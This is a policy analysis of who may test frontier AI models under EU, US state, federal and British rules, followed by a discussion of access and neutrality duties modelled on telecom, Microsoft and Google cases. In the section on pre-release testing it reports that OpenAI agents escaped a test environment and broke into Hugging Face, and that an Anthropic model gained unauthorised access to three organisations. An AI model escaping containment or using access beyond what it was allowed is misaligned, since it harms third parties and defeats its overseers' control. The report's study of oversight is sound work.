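Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to order a developer to provide access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. California and New York require large developers to publish information about their testing, but not to give outside testers access. The US and British governments have relied mainly on voluntary agreements with developers. Competition law adds little, since most evaluators aren't competitors.

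### The Commission's power to evaluate

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer is obeying the Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The panel can issue a warning by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An outside researcher could send evidence to the panel but couldn't require it to act.

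The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows much deeper access than most invited evaluators get. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the means to inspect and change a model's internal state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also set a minimum speed for the service. The developer must remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, so it would probably have to turn off a filter that blocked most biology questions for a biology test. The Commission can also require that its activity not be logged, because the developer could otherwise read the test questions and train the model on them.

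A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

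The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. That could count against METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose agreements with frontier developers have given them the most experience inside those companies. Appointed experts must also keep business secrets confidential, so they don't have the right to publish everything they find.

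The AI Office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered, among other things, how developers allow independent external testing, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. By early December, there was no report that the Commission had used Article 92 to demand access to a model.

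### Evaluators the developer chooses

The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this if a model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days.

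After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to its reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. This covers most of what an ordinary account doesn't give evaluators. But the developer selects the evaluators, and a researcher it turns away can't enforce the promise.

The AI Office is trying to limit developers' freedom to pick friendly testers. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A developer could still choose among evaluators with good scores, but the Office would have a published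 reason to discount a test by an evaluator with a bad score.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The first serious dispute over these powers concerns accidents in developers' laboratories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during a test. Both developers voluntarily gave the Commission documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. If the replies are also insufficient, the Office will have one of its two grounds for demanding access to a model.

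Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The developers' best defence is the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. As Apollo Research quotes it, the article excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The stated reason, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that the Act should respect scientific freedom and not undermine research. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover an accident during a test, even if the test damages somebody else's computers.

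The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks across a model's whole life, from the start of its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her there was no clear consensus, because the Act regulates products and an unreleased model isn't obviously a product yet. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and neither company planned to attack anyone.

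The Commission's case is stronger if the developer later sold the model, because the accident is then evidence of how the developer assessed the risks of a product. The Commission could also rely on Apollo Research's reading that the exemption ends with any deployment, including inside the company, though Apollo accepts that this is uncertain for general-purpose models. On that reading, the Act could have applied to Claude Mythos Preview during the six weeks that Anthropic's staff used it before the company announced it.

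If the developers' reading prevails, the Commission could inspect the models that customers buy but might not be able to inspect a more dangerous model that a developer keeps for itself. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

### Researchers' rights against social networks

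Independent researchers have a stronger right to study social networks than to study AI models. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets them apply for internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, to study risks to the public. They apply to a national regulator, not to the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge.

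Once the regulator approves a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The company therefore can't choose who studies it, and it can cite trade secrets to ask for a different form of access but not to refuse outright. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for developers of general-purpose models.

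A similar rule for AI models would solve much of the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators. The rule would need some changes because a platform can hand over its data once, while an evaluator needs to query a model repeatedly, sometimes with its safeguards turned off.

The Digital Services Act also shows that a legal right to access can take years to become usable. The Act came into force in November 2022, but researchers couldn't apply for internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The Commission was slow to enforce a separate right to public data. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers. After a similar wait, an evaluator would be testing a frontier model that its developer had already replaced. The Commission avoided part of this delay under the AI Act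 by adopting rules on model access two weeks before its enforcement powers began.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and when they release a model they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

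New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. It does not give outside testers a right to access developers' models.

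Lawmakers in both states also considered requiring annual third-party audits. California's governor vetoed a bill with that requirement in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that bills in New York and Illinois contained the same requirement, but the final New York law omitted it. The disclosure laws that both states passed can still help evaluators, because the attorney general can enforce them against a developer that publishes a false account of its testing.

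### Testing agreements with governments

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements, and the two bodies have tested some models together.

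The agreements have produced useful work. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. It had a strong reason to cooperate, since the testers were finding faults in its product before criminals did.

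Cooperation is less certain when a test might delay a release. Google gave Britain's institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model publicly in March 2025, *Time* reported that August. British lawmakers complained that this broke a promise Google made at a 2024 summit, but the institute could not penalize the company. Government policy can change too. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

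### The rival federal bills

Congress has considered several ways to make voluntary testing mandatory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department run the tests. Before deploying an advanced model, a developer would have to take part and hand over its code, training data or weights on request. The penalty for not complying would be at least $1 million a day. Because the bill requires only participation, a bad result would not by itself block a release.

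Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a rival bill on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A single violation lasting 30 days could cost $7.5 million. That is far less than the EU's maximum fine for a large developer, but because the penalty grows each day, the developer has a reason to give evaluators access quickly.

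Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence under the draft. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress.

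Without licences, a university group or small nonprofit could qualify without a long application, but a developer could also more easily hire a tester who asks few questions. The AI Office's planned scores are a possible compromise, since they would let many evaluators work while showing the public which ones to trust.

The court requirement is harder to defend. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen, but nobody knows of a criminal trying to use it. The risk is serious but not clearly imminent, so a judge might have to let sales continue. In Europe, the Commission could suspend sales if it had preliminary evidence of a breach and there was an urgent risk of serious damage. The developer could go to court afterwards. Officials could more easily suspend sales by mistake under this approach, but an unnecessary suspension is easier to reverse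 than a catastrophe.

### Who still has no right

Governments, approved auditors and independent researchers have very different legal positions.

| Who wants to test | In the EU | In the United States | In Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government | The Commission can order access and fine a developer that refuses | By agreement, with some state rights to information | By agreement |
| An approved auditor | If the Commission appoints it, or a developer chooses it under the Code | If the developer invites it | If the developer invites it |
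| An independent researcher | No right to test a model, only a right to data from large platforms | No right | No right |

Independent researchers have to rely on ordinary accounts, which the developer can close. A safe harbor like the one Abraham and Bucknall want for benchmarking would protect such work, but it would not give researchers access to a model's weights or remove its filters. Companies that build on a model are slightly better off in Europe, where they can complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken the Act. However, a successful complaint wouldn't entitle them to test the model themselves.

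### The case against mandates

Security is the strongest objection. Each copy of a model's weights outside the developer's systems is another target for thieves, and switching off logging, which the Commission can require, removes one way of noticing a stolen password. The regulation partly addresses these risks. The Commission can have logging disabled only as far as the evaluation requires, and it must check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. It could also have experts work on the developer's premises.

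Developers also worry about their trade secrets, since an expert who has studied one developer's training methods may later work for another. Confidentiality duties forbid the expert from passing on documents, but the expert will still remember any good ideas in them. This is a reason to restrict who sees training code, but a weak reason to refuse tests that need only the model's answers.

A $500,000 evaluation would be trivial for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but it would take 5% of the revenue of one with $10 million. California's revenue threshold mostly solves this problem. But a small developer could still build a dangerous model, so it would be better to base the requirement on a test of the model's capabilities than on revenue alone, if regulators could run an inexpensive version of that test first.

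When audits are mandatory, auditors may also try to please the companies that pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

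The experiment suggests that a developer should pay for its evaluation without choosing the evaluator. This would be harder to arrange for AI than for factory emissions. Many firms can do the routine work of measuring smoke, but few organisations can test a frontier model well, and several of those already depend on developers for access.

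## How would a duty to give access work in practice?

Rules requiring access have to specify who must supply whom, at what price and quality, and who resolves disputes before the model in question is out of date. The most detailed proposal for frontier models clearly defines what it forbids but leaves pricing and enforcement largely open. When telephone companies, Microsoft and Google had to give competitors access to something they controlled, the competitors usually benefited, but only after years of argument over the terms.

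### The draft neutrality law

Ramzanali and Rajan's sample legislation for a neutrality rule would cover any company that offers a foundation model, their term for a broadly trained model that others can adapt, and anyone who owns or controls such a company. It sets no minimum revenue, number of users or market share, so a startup would not have to prove that the developer has market power, the point on which most of its antitrust claims would fail. But the draft defines a foundation model so loosely that the law could apply to a two-person company that sells a spelling checker.

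The general rule copies language from the Communications Act of 1934. It forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability and the versions of a model they can use. The developer's own products and the companies it has invested in both count as customers. A developer could still sell faster service at a higher price if it offered the same tiers to everyone.

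The draft also bans five specific practices:

- bundling access to a model with a product that the model does not need
- favouring affiliated companies when computing capacity is short
- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- using a customer's private business information to compete with it
- making access depend on any of the practices above

The ban on bundles may go further than its drafters intended. Read literally, it could outlaw a Claude subscription that includes Claude Code or an office suite with Gemini built in, because each combines a model with a separate product. That would help outside coding tools such as OpenCode, but many people who buy these bundles would lose a discount.

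Developers would have to publish their prices, their policies on denying service and their rules for giving some requests priority. They would not have to serve companies controlled by a foreign adversary such as China, or companies on US sanctions, export-control or national security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also want to let developers act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents, but the draft says that nothing in the law requires a developer to protect against such activity, when it should say that nothing prevents it.

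That mistake is easy to correct. A harder problem is that the draft does not mention distillation. An American rival that openly bought Claude's answers to train its own model would not be on any government list or be deceiving anyone. It could claim to be in the same position as any other large customer. Anthropic would have to persuade a regulator that the rival's purpose made it different, and the draft gives the regulator no guidance.

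Ramzanali and Rajan write that under their rule Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf, charged it more or slowed its service. That is probably right, but Anthropic could have contested it. The ban on favouring affiliates applies only if the scarce capacity goes to an affiliate, and Anthropic said it wanted the capacity for other partners. It could also have argued that a customer about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to one that would stay independent. A regulator should reject that argument, because Windsurf was using Claude in the same way before and after the news of the deal.

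Time would have been the bigger problem for Windsurf, which had five days' notice, because a regulator might take months. The draft gives no one the power to restore service while a complaint is pending, which is what a startup in Windsurf's position would need most. It also does not choose an enforcer, though Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the FTC, the FCC or a new digital regulator, perhaps alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits.

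### Other ways to impose a duty

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. A Senate committee approved it in 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Brookings thinks such a law is necessary to protect application companies but unlikely to pass in the current political climate.

The bill was narrower than the Vanderbilt draft. It would have covered only platforms that the FTC and the Justice Department had designated, and a platform needed at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users in the United States, among other conditions, to qualify. The main bans on self-preferencing and discrimination applied only to conduct that materially harmed competition. These limits would have spared small companies but also brought back some of the arguments about market power that the Vanderbilt draft avoids.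 Ramzanali and Rajan think the bill would probably have covered AI models. A chatbot would fit its definition of a platform more easily than an API, because the definition centres on services that host content, sales or searches.

Some writers would go further and treat AI as a public utility. Ramzanali and Rajan quote Matt Huber and Holly Buck, who suggested in *Jacobin* in 2025 that large AI systems could be "forced to provide reasonable rates and access". A utility regulator normally sets prices and requires the company to serve everyone in its area, whereas a neutrality rule allows high prices as long as similar customers pay the same. Price regulation suits a water company, whose product and costs change slowly, better than a market where several suppliers compete and a model may be obsolete before regulators finish setting its price.

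Developers could also make promises voluntarily. In February 2024 Microsoft published AI access principles, including a promise not to use private data from developers who build AI on its cloud service to compete with them. The FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, so such commitments have some force. But a company can withdraw them, and Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that developers will accept real limits without pressure from policymakers.

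The FTC might be able to write a neutrality rule under its existing power over unfair methods of competition. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute because they think such a rule would certainly end up in court.

### Telephone lines and broadband

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors, including the wires into customers' homes. The FCC based the rents on what an efficient modern network would cost, which could be much less than the companies had spent on their existing networks. The companies fought the rules for eight years. The Supreme Court upheld the pricing method in 2002, but a lower court twice struck down the FCC's list of what the companies had to share.

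Competitors gained customers while the duty lasted. By the end of 2004 they served about 18% of ordinary telephone lines, often by renting everything they needed from the local company. The FCC then ended the duty to lease switching equipment, which that approach required. AT&T, by then one of these competitors, had already stopped seeking new household customers. Many competitors still depended on the local company's network, although one aim of the Act was to help them become independent of it.

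Economists disagree about how the duty affected investment. Robert Willig and colleagues found in 2002 that local companies invested more where rents were lower, perhaps because competition forced them to. Willig's team did the work for AT&T, which wanted low rents. Thomas Hazlett and Anil Caliskan reported in *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation* (2008) that broadband over telephone lines grew faster after the FCC stopped requiring companies to share those lines. But demand for broadband was also rising quickly, so the rule change may not have caused the faster growth.

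In the broadest of these studies, *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller examined more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over a decade. Stronger access rules were associated with lower investment by the incumbents and by each individual competitor. Developers' worry about investment therefore deserves weight, at least when a regulator sets the price low. A year of low access prices would do more damage to an AI developer than to a telephone company, because a better model may replace a frontier model within months, while a telephone wire can earn money for decades.

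Net neutrality rules are closer to the Vanderbilt proposal because they regulate treatment more than price. In 2015 the FCC adopted rules barring broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or giving priority to websites that paid for it. It repealed them in 2017 and voted to restore them in 2024. A federal appeals court suspended the new version before it took effect and struck it down in January 2025. California kept its own law, which another appeals court had upheld in 2022.

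The evidence on investment is again mixed. In a 2019 study, Christopher Hooton found that the American rule changes had no effect, though he worked for a trade association of internet companies that supported neutrality. In 2022, Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues compared OECD countries and estimated that neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre networks by more than a fifth. The American history shows more clearly that a startup can't plan around a right that changes with each administration.

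Broadband neutrality is also easier to check than neutrality in model access. If a provider slows one company's videos, a customer can compare download speeds. A model may give different answers to the same question even when the developer has changed nothing, so a startup would need many tests to show that the answers it receives had become worse.

### Microsoft's protocols

A 2002 judgment in the US antitrust case against Microsoft required the company to license its protocols, the technical rules by which Windows computers exchange data with Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's first documentation of the protocols was so poor that the company agreed in 2006 to rewrite it, and the court kept the licensing requirement in force until 2011, more than three years past its original end date. In *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007), William Page and Seldon Childers described the requirement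 as by far the most difficult part of the judgment to carry out.

In March 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to make similar disclosures. It fined the company €280.5 million in 2006 because the information was incomplete, and €899 million in 2008 because Microsoft had charged too much for it. A court later reduced the second fine to €860 million.

The effect of a duty to give access depends heavily on its terms, as Microsoft's changing price shows. Microsoft first asked for royalties of 2.98% of a competitor's product revenue for the information and 3.87% for the related patents. A company with €10 million in annual sales would have paid €685,000 a year for both. In October 2007 Microsoft cut the price of the information alone to a single payment of €10,000. Two months later the developers of Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows computers, obtained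 the documents on those terms, almost four years after the Commission's order.

An AI developer would have less to document, since its API already works for outsiders. Disputes would more likely be about price and quality.

### Google's search data

In two recent cases, American courts ordered Google to help its competitors. In September 2026, a federal court in Virginia required Google to integrate its advertising products closely with those of its rivals, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The earlier order, from the search case in Washington, is more useful here because AI companies can benefit from it. Both courts had already found that Google broke antitrust law, so neither order gives rivals of other companies a general right to access.

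Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had protected its search monopoly with exclusive contracts. His final judgment, issued in December 2025, gives approved competitors two main benefits. According to the blog post *Google Search Remedies*, they can buy a one-time copy of certain search data at marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying it. They can also show Google's search results to their own users while they improve their technology. FindLaw reports that they may do this for up to 40% of their queries in the first year and a smaller share later.

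Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a competitor qualifies if it meets security standards, accepts regular audits, poses no national security risk and shows a plan to compete. It must requalify each year. Google had asked for yearly checks because companies might claim they intended to compete, obtain valuable data and then abandon the plan. The Justice Department called this unnecessary red tape, but Judge Mehta thought an audit after the fact would come too late.

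A similar approval system could help with frontier models, because a regulator could check a company once and the developer would not have to trust every applicant. Mehta also distinguished between using Google's results and learning from them. Competitors may use the one-time data to improve their products, but he agreed that they should not be able to train language models on the search results they show to users. A neutrality law could similarly distinguish between companies that build applications on a model and companies that use its outputs to train their own.

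The order also shows how much supervision access requires. A Technical Committee of experts advises on the licence terms, hears complaints and recommends which competitors to approve. Google may object to almost any of its recommendations. Mehta wrote that he was "wary of being called in as a referee to the minutiae" of the judgment, but by May 2026 he was settling a dispute about how much of competitors' confidential information Google could see, as the court's *Order* (2026) records. Competitors must describe their future products when they apply for approval, so seeing all of it would have revealed their plans to Google. Mehta let Google see only what it needed to make its objections.

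That same month, MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported that Mehta had refused to suspend the sharing duties during Google's appeal. He agreed with the Justice Department that sharing was still months away. The department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. Google says in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that forced sharing would endanger privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. The enforcers have also appealed, seeking stronger remedies, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

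Europe began earlier and ran into a different problem. The Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer search data to rival search engines since March 2024. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), the data Google offered was on average four and a half months old and left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had made in the past 13 months. This threshold protected privacy but removed almost all the rare searches, which competitors needed most.

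In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to supply daily search records at a price based on its costs, and to include AI chatbot providers among the buyers. The Commission's reasoning fills more than 300 pages, and the new licences begin in January 2027, nearly three years after the duty took effect. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a complaint from DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine, that licensees face outside audits while nobody outside Google checks its cost figures. Outsiders would find an AI developer's cost of answering a request just as hard to verify.

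### What should access cost?

Economists have a standard answer for an owner that competes with the company it supplies, called the efficient component pricing rule. It sets the access price at

$$a = c + \pi$$

where $c$ is the owner's cost of supplying access and $\pi$ is the profit it loses on its own product by doing so.

Suppose a developer sells its coding tool for $100 a month. For each user, running the model costs $40 and running the rest of the tool costs $20, which leaves a profit of $40. If a startup takes that user, the developer still has to run the model but loses the profit. The rule therefore sets the access price at $80, which is the $40 cost of running the model plus the $40 in lost profit.

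A startup that can run its own tool for $15 then has total costs of $95 and can undercut the developer, while one that needs $25 has total costs of $105 and can't. The rule therefore lets in only startups that are more efficient than the developer, and the developer has no financial reason to refuse them.

Customers gain much less. The price falls from $100 to $95 at best, because the rule protects the developer's whole profit, even if it comes from a monopoly. If the startup paid only the $40 cost of running the model, it could charge as little as $55. The FCC rejected the rule for telephone networks in 1996 partly for this reason. But in 1994, New Zealand's highest court at the time accepted that a dominant telephone company could charge on this basis.

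The access price also depends on how many users the developer loses by supplying the startup. If only half of the startup's users would otherwise have bought the developer's tool, the average lost profit is $20 and the access price falls to $60. If the startup could serve the same users equally well with another company's model, the developer would lose them whether or not it gave access, so its lost profit from giving access would be zero and the price would be $40. Competition between developers therefore removes much of the need for a regulator to limit access prices.

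The rule fails when a rival wants to train on the outputs. The developer loses no customers when it sells them. It loses profit later, if the rival's new model succeeds, and nobody knows how much. Suppose the outputs cost $2 million to produce, a successful rival model would take $200 million of profit a year from the developer, and the training data would bring the rival's model out either six months or two years sooner.

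| Chance that the rival's model succeeds | Time gained from the outputs | Expected lost profit | Access price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | $10 million | $12 million |
| 50% | 6 months | $50 million | $52 million |
| 50% | 2 years | $200 million | $202 million |

Each side could defend its preferred row, and the highest price is almost 17 times the lowest. The price would also have to depend on what the buyer did with the text, because a bank could buy identical answers without reducing the developer's future sales. A regulator that can't set a sensible price for training data should probably not require developers to sell it.

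Mehta avoided these calculations by requiring Google to offer search results on terms no worse than those any other customer gets. Google objected that this would reduce the money it expected to make, and he answered that those expectations came from its illegal conduct. A developer that had built its lead lawfully could reasonably ask for more protection.

Equal terms are still the most practical starting point for application companies, because developers already publish their prices. Discounts would complicate this, though. If a bank gets 30% off for promising to buy a large volume, a small startup should get the same discount only if it makes the same promise.

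### Who decides quality, queues and launch days?

A fair price is of little use to a startup if the developer serves its requests last. Suppose a developer can handle 1,000 requests a second at the busiest time of day, when its own products send 500 and outside customers send 750. Equal treatment would mean immediately serving 80% of each group's requests, or 400 and 600. If the developer served all of its own requests first, it could immediately serve only 500 of the outside requests, or two-thirds. An auditor could detect this preference in the server records.

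Paid priority makes the audit harder. A developer could offer everyone a fast tier at double the price and put its own tool on it. The startup would pay the extra money to another company, while the developer would only move money between its own departments. A regulator would need separate accounts for the model and the tool to see whether the tool would still make a profit at the price outsiders pay.

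A developer's application team may have weeks to adapt its product to a new model before startups get access. The draft's reference to "version availability" suggests that startups should get the model at the same time as that team, but a developer has good reasons to test a dangerous model internally first. As a compromise, safety staff could start early while the developer's application team waits until outside application companies get access. This might be hard to arrange if the same engineers do both jobs.

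Regulators would find it hard to judge quality directly. They can more easily require that a startup and the developer's own product use the same labelled version of a model, and that the developer announce any change. A small technical body with access to the records could deal with most complaints, leaving appeals to the regulator and the courts. The Google case suggests that even this arrangement would be slow if the developer could contest every decision.

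### Narrower duties

A law could leave developers free to choose their customers and regulate only how they end a relationship. The simplest such rule would require notice, for example 90 days, before a developer cuts off a paying customer for commercial reasons, but allow immediate suspension for fraud or serious danger. The best open-weight models trail frontier models by about three months, so by the time its access ended, a startup could expect to find one roughly as good as the model it was losing, if its customers would accept a Chinese model.

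A customer suspected of distillation could use those 90 days to collect more answers. The developer could limit the customer to its usual volume during that time. The rule would also not protect accounts opened under false names.

A duty to give reasons would make notice more useful. Since 2020 the EU has required online marketplaces and app stores to tell businesses why they are being removed, and larger ones to run a complaints system. A developer could say whether it was acting because of safety, fraud, capacity or competition without revealing how it detects misuse. If the customer appealed, an independent reviewer could see the detailed evidence in confidence, much as Mehta lets lawyers see material that their clients may not. The reviewer would also need the power to restore service within days, because a startup could lose its customers while it waited for a decision.

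A benchmarking exception would let anyone, including a rival, measure a model and publish the results, while still banning training on the model's answers. It could require rivals that use it to accept tests of their own models in return, as Databricks' terms do. Even with a limit on volume, a rival could secretly train on the answers it collected, since ten runs of a 1,000-question test produce 10,000 of them. But training on such small sets has brought only modest gains, so the developer would risk fairly little.

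A neutral third party could reduce that risk further. Some national statistics offices already run researchers' programs on confidential data and return only the results. A testing laboratory could similarly put questions from a rival or a university to a model such as Claude and return the scores but not the answers. The rival would still learn where its own model was weaker, but it would have no answers to train on. Researchers who need to read the answers, for example to study deception, would have to work inside the laboratory.

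The third party would need to be independent of developers, which rules out candidates such as Amazon. It already resells Claude, but it has invested in Anthropic and competes with other developers. A laboratory also couldn't help a startup that sells a coding tool, because the startup's customers need millions of instant answers. For application companies, notice and a fast appeal would be more useful than neutral testing. Neither would guarantee access, but a regulator could enforce both without setting a price or deciding how good a model's answers should be.
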